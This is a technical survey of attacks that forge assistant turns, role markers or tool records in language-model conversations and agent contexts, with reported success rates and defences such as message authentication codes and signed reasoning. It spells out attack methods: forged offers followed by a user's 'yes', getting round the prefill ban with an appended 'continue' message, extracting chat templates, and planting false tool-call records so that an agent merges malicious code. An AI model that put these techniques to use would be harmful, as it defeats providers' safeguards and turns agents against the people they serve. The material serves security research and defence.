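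The caller sends a conversation in which a user raises a restricted subject. In the forged assistant turn, the model appears to discuss the subject briefly, offer to continue and ask whether the user wants the restricted material. The final user message accepts. In the shop, a harmless equivalent would be a forged turn in which the assistant mentions the 30-day refund limit, offers to make an exception for order 1042 and asks whether to go ahead, followed by a customer's "yes".

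A filter that examined only the latest user message would find nothing objectionable in that "yes", because all the content is in the turn attributed to the model. According to *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), Microsoft's blog post accompanying the paper, the attack takes a single request because no real conversation has to happen first. Microsoft has added the attack to PyRIT, its open-source tool for testing AI systems.

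Russinovich and Salem tested 18 models on 11 tasks, ranging from instructions for weapons and drugs to a rant full of swearing. They tried each task up to five times per model, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Both Llama 2 models resisted all 11 tasks, and OpenAI's o1 resisted five. Most of the others complied with nearly everything, and the two Llama 3.1 models, though newer than Llama 2, complied with all 11.

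Counting the best of five attempts makes a model look weaker than it would in a single conversation. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5$$

so a model that gives in only 20% of the time would still have a 67% chance of counting as vulnerable. Russinovich and Salem report that most tasks succeeded on the first attempt, which suggests that the true rates were often much higher than that, but they don't give them.

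A bigger gap is that the researchers don't report a baseline, meaning how often the models complied when someone simply asked. The models probably rarely gave weapons instructions on request, but many models would write an angry rant or a fight scene, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that the forged turn had an effect. A baseline would also help to explain why Llama 2 resisted. It may have detected something wrong with the history, or it may have refused such subjects in any context.

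Russinovich and Salem also noticed that a model that had complied on one subject could become more willing to discuss related ones, but again they gave no figures. If so, the forgery only has to work once, because the model writes the later replies itself and keeps complying.

Microsoft states that ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible to the attack because they keep the conversation on their servers. This protection comes from the product, and GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, still complied with most of the tasks when the researchers supplied the conversation history. People who run open-weight models on their own computers control the whole input, so there is no server to reject a forged turn.

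All the models in the test date from March 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist better, as they seemed to in Wang and colleagues' tests on inserted misconduct.

### Misplaced trust or plain consistency

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, propose the Asymmetric Safety Alignment hypothesis to explain attacks of this kind. Safety training shows a model many harmful requests in user turns and rewards it for refusing them. The assistant turns in the training data are, by design, good answers. The model therefore learns to scrutinize what users write, but is not trained to scrutinize text labeled as its own.

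They write the behaviour that training does teach as

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{role} = \text{user},\ \text{content harmful})$$

and the behaviour they consider missing as

$$P(\text{self-correction} \mid \text{role} = \text{model},\ \text{content harmful},\ \text{content not in the actual history})$$

The last condition in the second expression is hard for a model to check, because it can only guess from the wording whether a turn was in the actual history. But training can teach it to back away from harmful assistant text whoever wrote it. The model doesn't need to suspect a forgery to do this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 often reversed a forged judgment while treating it as its own mistake.

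Duan and Qian tested their attack on an image-generating version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose API accepts a history with turns labelled "user" and "model". They put the harmful instructions in a forged model turn and followed it with an innocuous user message. According to the abstract, this had a significantly higher success rate than established attacks through user turns, but the paper contains no numbers to support that. The results section has only a few sample images, and the promised ablation studies, which would remove parts of the attack to see which ones matter, are missing. In the version dated September 2025, the discussion and conclusion read only "Work in progress". The images show that the attack can work on this model, but not how often it works, why it works, or whether it works better than attacks through user turns.

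A simpler explanation requires no special trust in the assistant label. A language model continues text in a way that fits what came before, and it couldn't hold a useful conversation otherwise. When the shop's assistant asks for an order number and the customer types "1042", the number means nothing without the question. The meaning of "yes" likewise depends on the offer before it. In ordinary dialogues, an assistant that offers to do something and gets a "yes" nearly always does it. Refusals tend to come earlier, in response to the request itself, so the training data may contain few examples of an assistant making a harmful offer and then withdrawing it.

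Genuine assistant turns can also lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Russinovich and Salem had previously developed an attack called Crescendo with Ronen Eldan, which opens with an innocent question and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's real reply to the last. An article from USENIX, an association for computing research, attributes Crescendo's success to the model's tendency to follow conversational patterns and build on its own earlier outputs. In the article's example, Crescendo worked on ChatGPT and Gemini Ultra after they had rejected the direct request. ChatGPT's history was on OpenAI's servers, and every assistant turn in it was authentic. Crescendo would therefore work just as well on a model that could detect every forged turn.

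Crescendo doesn't refute Duan and Qian, because misplaced trust in assistant turns would apply to real ones as much as to forged ones. Changing the label while keeping the words the same would separate the two explanations. One group of conversations would have the offer in an assistant turn and another in a user turn, perhaps as a quotation from an earlier chat. If compliance were much lower in the second group, the label would explain much of the effect. If it were about the same, the wording and the order of events would explain most of it.

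Neither paper ran this comparison. The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues' trials of plain-text labels, in which the assistant label helped a hidden command less than the user label did. That result doesn't suggest that models place exceptional trust in the assistant role, but it is weak evidence because a hidden command is quite different from a forged promise.

### Which APIs accept what

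Providers treat complete earlier turns and prefill differently. Their documentation, as of November 2026, comes to this:

| Model or service | Caller-written assistant turns earlier in the history | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | accepted | accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | accepted | rejected with an error |
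| Claude Haiku 5.5 | accepted | can return an error |
| OpenAI, history sent with each request | accepted | not described in its guide |
| OpenAI, stored conversations | accepted | not described in its guide |
| Open-weight models that the caller runs | accepted | accepted |

Anthropic's *Errors* lists Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview as models that reject prefill. A separate Anthropic guide adds the Fable and Mythos models in the table. Neither mentions Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, but *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*, from the documentation of the agent framework Agno, treats every Claude model from version 4.6 on as not supporting prefill. Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so callers who depend on prefill will soon have few Claude models left.

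The error page suggests replacements, such as structured outputs, which make the API return data in a set format, but it doesn't explain why prefills were withdrawn. One reason may be that the model reasons before it answers, and there is no natural place for that reasoning if the caller has already written the start of the answer. OpenClaw removes prefills from requests to Claude when reasoning is on.

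Anthropic allows one exception. If a model refuses partway through a reply, the API can issue a token that lets the caller retry on another model, with the partial reply added as the final assistant message. The token authorises that one prefill, even on a model that normally rejects prefills. It works for five minutes, only within the same organisation and for the same request, and a mismatch returns an error. The prefill is therefore meant to be text that a Claude model has just generated.

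OpenAI keeps the record of its stored conversations, but the caller can still write assistant messages into them. *Create a conversation* lets the caller supply up to 20 initial items, and *Create items* lets the caller add more later, up to 20 at a time. Both accept the assistant role. OpenAI's documentation describes such messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", which is an assumption about their origin, not a check. When the developer on OpenAI's forum added the hard-coded bot message, the server returned it with a message identifier and the status "completed". Alibaba Cloud also accepts items with the assistant role in its stored conversations.

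This limits Microsoft's point about server-held history. People using the ChatGPT website can't add items to the record, so the record contains what the model wrote. But a developer using stored conversations can add items, and the server will keep a forged turn along with the real ones.

### Forged turns after the end of prefill

Withdrawing prefill changes what a caller can do with the end of the sequence. Using the earlier notation, with $y$ for the caller's text, a prefilled request ends like this:

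$$\dots \oplus e \oplus A \oplus y$$

The prompt leaves the assistant turn open, so the model's next token has to continue the caller's text $y$. If the caller writes "Your refund for order 1042 is approved and will arrive on", the likely continuation is a date. To generate an objection, the model would have to break off mid-sentence.

The restriction applies only to the last message. In cormierjohn, in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.7 on the Databricks platform, the error states that the conversation "must end with a user message". A caller can satisfy that rule by adding one:

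$$\dots \oplus e \oplus A \oplus y \oplus e \oplus U \oplus g \oplus e \oplus A$$

Here $g$ can be a single word. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes software that adds this message automatically, with the default text "continue", so that honest applications don't fail when their history ends with an assistant turn. The assistant text that the API would have rejected at the end of the list is then an ordinary earlier turn.

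The caller no longer controls how the reply begins, because the model starts a new one after $g$. The model can reason first, look up order 1042 or take back the approval, and a prefilled brace can't force it to begin with JSON. But the Context Compliance Attack never needed that control, because its forged turn always comes before a user's "yes". Opus 4.5 also detected forged earlier turns less often than any other kind of tampering.

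## Forged turns inside user messages and retrieved data

The Context Compliance Attack requires write access to the message list. A forger without that access has to fit the whole invented exchange into text that the application will label as a user message or a tool result. The text could be typed into a chat box, or placed in a web page, email or product review that an agent retrieves through a tool.

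What a forger gains from a forged turn depends on whether it sits in a user message or in retrieved data. The shop's customer already speaks as the user, so forging another user turn adds little, and the customer gains more from text that looks like the assistant's or the shop's. A stranger who posts a product review starts with less authority, because the review reaches the model in the tool role, and developers increasingly train models to give tool results the least authority. The stranger therefore gains authority even from a forged user turn.

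| | User typing into a chat box | Third party whose text an agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | the content of user messages | part of a page, email, comment or file |
| Role the application assigns | user | tool |
| What a forgery can gain | the assistant's apparent agreement, or the authority of system instructions | the user's or system's authority, or the trust an agent places in its own records |
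| Who is harmed | mainly the shop or provider whose rules the user gets around | mainly the person the agent works for |

### Sample dialogues and forged openings

One early attack from the user's position used quantity. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled a single prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. A handful of exchanges did little, but hundreds often worked. The improvement followed a power law:

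$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n)] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of invented exchanges, and $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ are constants fitted to the results. The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more probable. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, quadrupling the number of exchanges would halve the first term on the right.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ about the same. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many exchanges if training doubled $C$, and a long context window may well have room for them. They attribute the attack's effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from examples in its input. The model doesn't have to mistake the examples for its own replies, so the attack could work even if every invented exchange were recognisably the user's text.

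ChatBug, from the same year, describes two attacks. Message overflow extends the user's message into the assistant's turn and forges the first few words of a cooperative answer. Format mismatch removes or replaces the template's markers. Jiang and colleagues tested both on 520 harmful instructions and had another model judge the replies. Llama 3 8B complied with none of the instructions when asked directly, 50% when the markers were missing, and 94% with the strongest form of overflow. The same form succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 2.1 and 48% on Claude 3 Opus.

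However, replacing Llama 3's markers with ChatML's raised its compliance only to 0.2%. Its refusals seem to have carried over to another recognisable chat format, but many were lost when there was no format at all. Removing the markers affected Llama 2 less, and it complied 13% of the time without them.

These figures are more relevant to callers than to people typing into a chat box. A customer can't remove markers that the shop's software adds afterwards. Overflow has a similar problem, because the template would add its text after the forged words and the model would start a new reply.

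### From the API to the chat box

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around both restrictions. The user types a complete past exchange into a single message, including the markers, and ends it with an open user line. If the software parses the markers, the user doesn't need the API.

The user has to know which template the model uses. Meng and colleagues identified it by putting markers from two candidate templates around a placeholder reply and asking the model to repeat its previous response. The model leaves out the markers it treats as structure and repeats those from the wrong template as text. The method identified the template about 90% of the time or better on three open-weight models, with up to five attempts in each of two arrangements. Changing the template to avoid this may make the model less helpful. When the researchers retrained the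 small Gemma 2 2B on Llama 3's format, its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8, although longer retraining might have recovered some of that.

They then built two kinds of false history. In the first, the assistant appears to have started answering a harmful request, and the user complains that it stopped too soon. In the second, the assistant appears to have done half of a word-substitution exercise, and finishing it leads to the harmful request. The second kind uses a pattern the researchers had noticed in two Llama models, which gave a harmful opening a higher probability after about 100 words of harmless text than immediately.

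The table shows the share of the same 520 harmful instructions that succeeded on a single attempt, as judged by the safety classifier LlamaGuard-2.

| Model | Unfinished answer | Word exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7% | 39.4% |
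| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% |

With ten attempts and a reworded request each time, the success rate reached 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o. The measured rate depends a good deal on the judge. With LlamaGuard-3, a newer classifier, as the judge, the single-attempt rate for the word exercise on GPT-4o was 73.9%.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the forged assistant turns. Both histories also contain a forged system message instructing the model to cooperate, and two exchanges in which the assistant promises to do so. On Llama 3 8B, removing the system message reduced the first attack's success rate from 57.1% to 1.0%. Removing the promises instead reduced it to 36.5%, and removing the unfinished answer and the complaint about it reduced it to 14.4%. On Gemma 2 9B, none of these changes brought the rate below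 79%. The forged assistant text helped, but on Llama 3 it had little effect without the forged system message.

Meng and colleagues also measured all these success rates through programming interfaces. They describe how a chat box could deliver the same history but don't report how often a chat box actually did so. The rates show what might happen to the shop if its software failed to escape typed markers and a false history got through.

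### Forged roles in tool results

A third-party attacker usually wants an agent to carry out a command that its user never gave. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether forged roles help with this. In its setup, a user gives an agent a task, the agent calls a tool, and the tool's result contains the attacker's command. The attacker controls that text but can't read the user's request or the agent's instructions.

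The researchers compared four payload types, combining two kinds of content with two kinds of formatting. The content is either a command with an attention-grabbing introduction or a seven-turn conversation that makes the command seem necessary and ends with the assistant agreeing to it. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked them by hand. The formatting is either plain text, with role names typed before each turn of a conversation, or the target model's own role markers. For a command without a conversation, the forged markers present the introduction as a system message and the command as a user message.

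They ran all four on six open-weight models, using two sets of simulated agent tasks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed every step of the injected command. The table gives the average success rates across the six models.

| Payload | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command in plain text | 15.13% | 5.18% |
| Command in forged role markers | 45.90% | 32.05% |
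| Conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Conversation in forged role markers | 52.33% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, role markers made a larger difference than the invented conversation, which did worse than a bare command until it had markers. On AgentDojo, the conversation was effective even in plain text. Qwen3-235B obeyed 60.9% of commands inside a plain-text conversation and 54.8% of bare commands in forged markers, so the conversation was slightly more effective than the markers for this model. Combining them raised its rate to 80.5%. On Kimi K2, however, adding the conversation to the forged markers cut success from 29.3% to 13.9%.

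An attack can keep the agent from completing its user's task even when the attacker fails. Qwen3-235B completed 80.7% of its AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain-text command in the tool result, and 28.3% with forged markers.

Chang and colleagues also added forged agent output to the bare command. One version added a brief statement of agreement in the model's reasoning format, and another added text in its tool-call format. On AgentDojo, the forged tool-call text raised success from 54.8% to 69.4% on Qwen3-235B and from 29.3% to 44.2% on Kimi K2, but lowered it slightly on gpt-oss-120b, from 51.4% to 47.4%.

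The experiment can't show whether the typed markers worked because they became real special tokens or because they merely looked convincing. The researchers reached the models through a commercial service, OpenRouter, and don't report how each provider's software handled the markers. There is some evidence that resemblance matters. When the researchers randomly altered 10% of the characters in the markers, the attack still beat plain text on all three models they tried, although some markers may have survived intact. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which read the same to a person but produce very different tokens, reduced the attack's success to about the plain-text level.

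GLM-4.5, by contrast, obeyed 57.2% of InjecAgent commands written in its own markers and at most 0.3% of those written in any other model's. This large a gap would make sense if its provider's software turned typed markers into real ones, but the model could also just be unusually sensitive to its own format.

### Weak markers and similar templates

Grok-2 was the exception in the main results. Forged markers raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which separates roles with little more than a light separator. A model that relies less on role markers in ordinary conversations is less likely to obey text because of them.

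This explanation fits InjecAgent better than AgentDojo, where the forged markers raised Grok-2's rate from 6.1% to 19.3%, a gain close to those of Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.5. A simpler factor may also be that the plain-text conversations already looked much like Grok-2's real format, which introduces a system message with the ordinary word "System" and a colon. On AgentDojo, the plain-text conversations succeeded 23.7% of the time, against 24.7% with the official markers. On InjecAgent, though, the official markers still did better, succeeding 10.4% of the time against 1.6% for plain text.

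An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent uses. To see whether one model's markers work on another, the researchers measured how alike the templates are. They joined each template's role markers into one string $T$, ran it through a model and averaged the final activations, then scaled the result to length 1. Calling that result $E(T)$, the similarity of two templates is

$$\text{similarity}(T, T') = E(T) \cdot E(T')$$

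which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Success tended to rise with similarity. Qwen3-235B obeyed 39.4% of InjecAgent commands in its own markers, 35.8% in Kimi K2's, which scored as very similar, and 3.1% in Grok-2's, which did not. Transfer between Qwen and Kimi also worked in the other direction. Both templates spell their end-of-turn token the same way, so a payload written for one contains a genuine marker of the other, which might explain some of the transfer without any judgment of likeness by the model.

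The other three of the nine models are closed and their templates are secret, so Chang and colleagues tried the open models' templates on them. Qwen's markers raised the share of injected commands that GPT-4o followed on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 31.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 1.4% to 27.4%. The researchers conclude that closed models probably use templates similar to those of their makers' open models. Results for xAI's Grok-3 only partly fit this conclusion. Grok-2's markers worked best against it on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent it followed 50.9% of commands in the markers of Google's Gemma 3 and 19.7% of those in Grok-2's. On AgentDojo, most of the borrowed templates worked less well against Gemini than plain text did.

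An attacker can also wrap a command in several models' markers at once, without guessing which markers the target model uses. This worked better than plain text on all three models tested and gave more consistent results than a template chosen at random.

All of these models are now more than a year old. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer ones and reported success rates of 32.3% on AgentDojo and 85.8% on InjecAgent, compared with 20.3% and 40.8% for the benchmarks' standard injections. The AgentDojo figures seem to come from one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, so they don't show how the largest models would do. In their own attack, the attacker reads the agent's real conversation with its user and justifies the command with a true detail, such as an earlier failed payment. This succeeded slightly more often, at 33.8% and 87.3%. An attacker who can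 read the real history may have little need to forge one.

### Records of steps the agent never took

The commands in these attacks ask an agent to do something its user didn't request, and developers have trained newer models to resist them. A false record can avoid that resistance because it leaves the user's task alone and changes the facts the agent works from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent retrieves into trusted data $D_T$, such as a sender's address filled in by the email system, and untrusted data $D_U$, such as the body of the email. With $I$ for the instructions, $D_A$ for the attacker's text and $\|$ for text inserted into other text, the attack succeeds when

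$$M(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx M(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

The model $M$ responds to text planted in the body of an email much as if the email system had supplied it, whereas in ordinary prompt injection $M$ responds as if the attacker's text were part of $I$.

Agents also trust the record of their own actions. In the demonstration closest to a forged assistant turn, a developer asks a coding agent to review a proposed change to a project and merge it if it is safe. Normally the agent reads the description of the change, then calls a second tool to fetch the code. The attacker writes a description that contains a false record of that second call, with harmless code as its result. The agent assumes it has already fetched the code, reviews the harmless version and merges the malicious one. The assistant normally writes tool calls, so the attacker has forged both an action by the model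 and the tool's result.

In the shop, a courier's delivery note might contain a false record of a database lookup showing that order 1042 qualifies for a refund. The assistant could then follow the refund policy correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

Choi and colleagues made the attack work on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but reported no success rates for these demonstrations. By default, all three agents ask for the user's approval before merging. This is weaker protection than it sounds because the on-screen explanation refers to a review that appears to have taken place. A developer who checked the code separately would find the problem, but that check is the work they had given to the agent.

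The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its tool records. The format is not public for these products, but the researchers extracted it from the models. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that this had worked, with varying effort, on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and that a company's smaller models tend to use the same format as its larger ones and are easier to extract it from. He also said that all three companies had confirmed the attack and that he knew of no fix. There were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

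The measured rates come from simpler tests. In one, researchers planted a false entry inside a comment in structured data, then asked six models questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment in a list. When the data was in JSON, the models returned the planted information 31% to 43% of the time. The software had escaped the attacker's quotation marks with backslashes, so an ordinary program would have read the false entry as plain text. Against GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% of the time with dollar signs in their place.

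Across the six models, a complete false entry succeeded about two to three times as often as a few stray false fields, so the overall shape of the entry mattered more than the punctuation.

Choi and colleagues also added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 injected commands. The two sets have different goals, so part of the gap may be due to some goals being easier to reach. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a model can become very good at ignoring injected commands while still believing injected factual claims.

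### One app writing into another's context

In these attacks, third parties rely on a tool to fetch their text, but some platforms let them write into the conversation more directly. ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, are programs by outside developers that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. Every app in a conversation shares its context with the others. The directory listed 888 apps in May 2026. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined a function that lets an app post a follow-up message for the model, for instance to request a summary of the app's results, and found 75 apps that use it.

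Researchers built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that books hotels. When the user asks about sights in Tokyo, the first app returns a genuine list and also posts a message with the false claim that the user is really going to Osaka. That message stays in the context, so when the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the booking app with Osaka as the location. The booking app works as intended and returns hotels in Osaka instead of Tokyo. In a second version, the planted message gets the model to call the booking app immediately, without a request from the user.

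The malicious app cannot call the booking app directly, but it can get the model to do so. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The user is likely to blame the booking app or assume ChatGPT made a mistake. If the shop had a ChatGPT app, a coupon app in the same conversation could make the model look up the wrong order, and the customer would complain to the shop.

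Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. They ran several fresh conversations for each but don't report how often the attacks succeeded, so the attacks may have worked every time on some models and only occasionally on others.

On five of the models, the planted message arrived in the tool role rather than posing as an assistant turn. On GPT-5.2 Thinking, the platform delivered it as a user message, and the researchers reworded it in the first person, as a traveller correcting a mistake. OpenAI's own software attached the wrong role marker in that case, so the app didn't need to imitate one.

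The function also accepted two settings that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention. One gave the app's text the priority of a system message, and the other hid the text from the user. The researchers found no outside app using either setting, and suspect that both exist for OpenAI's own apps. They reported their findings to OpenAI, but both settings still worked when the findings were published.

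## What the defences change

OpenAI can remove the two undocumented settings by changing its own software, because that software gave an app's text the wrong role. Most forged turns are harder to stop because the software labels the text as designed. The forger relies instead on write access to the history, on a model's tendency to identify speakers by style, or on an agent's freedom to act on whatever it reads. A defence usually deals with only one of these.

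### Typed markers

Escaping typed markers stops the shop's customer from making one message serialise as three. Some developers delete the markers instead, but attackers have found ways around such filters. Neither method stops a customer from imitating the assistant without markers.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, preprint, November 2026) tested a related defence, which strips the wrapper that makes a passage look like a command and gives the rest to the model as data. The researchers planted a false claim in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, along with an order to treat it as true. With the defence on, the model accepted the claim in none of 330 turns. They then reworded the claim as an established fact, without brackets or commanding language. The model accepted it in 49.5% of turns with the defence and 48.6% without it. This second comparison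 used only 20 conversations per condition, but the rates are too close to suggest that the defence had any effect.

### Keeping the history away from the caller

A caller who writes assistant turns doesn't need to imitate anything, so the remedy is to take the history out of the caller's control. The shop can do this simply by storing the conversation in its own database and accepting only the newest user message from the customer's browser.

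Many businesses use a ready-made chat plugin that may not check the conversation history for tampering. Giovanny and colleagues cite a study by Kaya and colleagues (2026) of 17 plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight sent the conversation history with no check on whether anyone had altered it. Forging the history made injection attacks three to eight times as successful.

Microsoft recommends keeping conversation history on the server to defend against the Context Compliance Attack, but notes that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. The server must also refuse assistant messages from the caller, and OpenAI's stored conversations accept them. Microsoft's cheaper proposal is to let the caller keep the history, with a cryptographic signature that allows the server to detect changes. Microsoft's paper tests neither defence.

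Both remedies need a server that the attacker doesn't control. For open-weight models, Microsoft suggests building the signature check into the model itself. That seems unlikely to work, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model or replace the software around it.

### A worked authentication code

A provider can authenticate a conversation history with a message authentication code. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains, the sender computes a short tag from a secret key and the message. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. In this case the provider's server is both sender and receiver, so it tags each message when it first receives or generates it, then checks the tags when the caller sends the history back.

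Let $K$ be the secret key, $r_i$ the role of message $i$ and $c_i$ its content. The simplest useful tag is

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(r_i, i, c_i)$$

In the shop's conversation, message 2 is the assistant's "I need to check that order first." Suppose the customer changes it to "I've approved the refund" and keeps the old tag. The server recomputes the tag from the new words, gets a different value and rejects the request. The customer can't compute the right tag without $K$, and the chance of guessing a 256-bit tag is 1 in $2^{256}$. The server also gets a different tag if the customer changes a message's role from user to assistant or moves the message, because its role and position are part of the input.

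The software has to mark where each field ends. If it only joined the fields, a user message "2 refunds" in position 1 and a user message " refunds" in position 12 would both become "user12 refunds" and get the same tag. The same kind of collision lets a user forge a turn by typing a marker.

The function used to compute the tag matters too. The paper's example hashes the key and message together. With SHA-256, a common hash function, this lets an attacker add text to the end of a message and compute a valid new tag without the key. Working systems generally use HMAC, which prevents this by applying the key in two rounds of hashing.

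The simple tag still has gaps. A customer could take an approval from position 2 of one conversation and paste it into position 2 of another, tag included. Adding a conversation identifier $s$ to the input prevents this. A customer could also ask the assistant to regenerate a reply, then combine the discarded version with messages that followed the second one. Including the previous message's tag prevents that, because each tag then depends on everything before it:

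$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_K(s, r_i, i, c_i, t_{i-1})$$

Even with this chain, the server will accept an old copy of the history. Suppose the assistant approves the refund in message 4, finds that the order is too old, and withdraws the approval in message 6. The customer can send back only the first four messages, and every tag will be valid. To catch this, the server has to store the latest tag for each conversation, which takes 32 bytes for a 256-bit tag.

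| Change to the history | Role, position and content | With conversation identifier | With previous tag too | With latest tag remembered too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a reply | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Relabelling a user message as the assistant's | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Swapping two messages | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Deleting a message from the middle | caught | caught | caught | caught |
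| Pasting in a message from the same position elsewhere | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Mixing two versions of one conversation | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Sending an older copy of the whole history | missed | missed | missed | caught |

Regenerated replies complicate the last column, because an honest user may want to return to an earlier version. *VCT* (2026) treats a conversation as a tree of branches, each with its own hash chain. It combines the ends of the branches in a Merkle tree, which hashes values together in pairs until one remains, and then combines all the conversations in an account the same way. The result is a single short value that represents the account's current state, including deletions.

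Tags can also protect the path between the model and the application. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) deals with agents that reach a model through an intermediary, which could alter a reply on the way back. In the paper's system, a gateway next to the model signs the parts of the reply that the model produced, and a small program next to the agent checks the signatures. The system also encrypts each message together with its session, turn and direction of travel. Including the direction should stop the intermediary from returning the user's words as if they were the model's.

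### What a valid tag doesn't cover

If the shop's customer types an entire invented exchange into one message, the server receives it in the user role and issues a tag for it. The tag is valid on the next call because the customer did send those words as a user message. The code authenticates $c_i$ as a string of characters and doesn't check whether the exchange it describes took place. If the tokeniser later parses typed markers in that string, the model will still receive a forged assistant turn. Authentication therefore doesn't replace escaping, because it checks the message list before serialisation and the collision happens afterwards.

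The same applies to retrieved data. A courier's note containing a false record of a database lookup is still a genuine tool result, so its tag will be valid. An assistant turn can also have a valid tag and be wrong, for example when a customer has spent several messages talking the assistant into promising a refund. The Crescendo attack also works over several messages, and it would pass every check in the table.

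Authentication also conflicts with honest uses of assistant turns written by developers, such as sample dialogues. If a provider issued assistant tags for any text a developer submitted, it would be authenticating forgeries. It could instead reject sample dialogues or give them a different label, such as "written by the developer". If it labelled them, it would need a way to show that label to the model.

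*A2AS* (2025) adds a code to the prompt, computed from a message's origin, content and metadata, so that software can validate each prompt before the model processes it. In its published example, the user's message has a code but the assistant's turn doesn't. Even if the model can read a code, software would still have to check it, because language models can't reliably compute cryptographic functions.

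### Signed reasoning at the large providers

Anthropic already authenticates part of the history. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API returns Claude's reasoning in blocks, each with a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. On many models the readable part of the block is empty by default, and the API ignores any text a caller writes there. This prevents the most direct way of forging Claude's reasoning, so a forger has to put imitation reasoning elsewhere, such as in a user message.

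In newer models, a feature called preserved thinking also ties each block to what came before it. If the caller has changed the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, Anthropic rejects the request by default. The caller can ask for the affected reasoning to be dropped instead. Each block also records the previous one, like the chained tag above. A caller can remove blocks from the start of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates every block after it.

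The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic's main stated purpose is to stop rivals from training models on Claude's reasoning. Without the rule, a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it. The technical guide also says that reasoning produced under one set of instructions shouldn't be replayable under different, possibly hostile ones.

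Visible replies seem to have much less protection. Anthropic tells developers that if a request fails the check, they can remove all the reasoning, keep each turn's text and tool calls, and try again. A caller can therefore still send an edited history as long as it contains no reasoning blocks, and the Context Compliance Attack doesn't need them.

There may be a smaller gap even when the caller leaves the blocks in. The check for each block covers the messages before it, but the visible reply comes after it in the same turn. If the caller changes "I need to check that order first" to an approval in the next request, nothing before the existing block has changed, so as documented the block should remain valid. Claude's next block would then be tied to the altered version. The guide doesn't discuss this case, and Anthropic may have other checks.

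Google's signatures are meant to maintain the continuity of the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 returns an encrypted record of its reasoning with a tool call, and the API gives an error if that signature is missing from the current turn. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, leaving one out of an ordinary text reply causes no error. Google also documents a value that skips validation for tool calls the API didn't generate, such as those from another company's model, and a forger could use it too. Google describes this value as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

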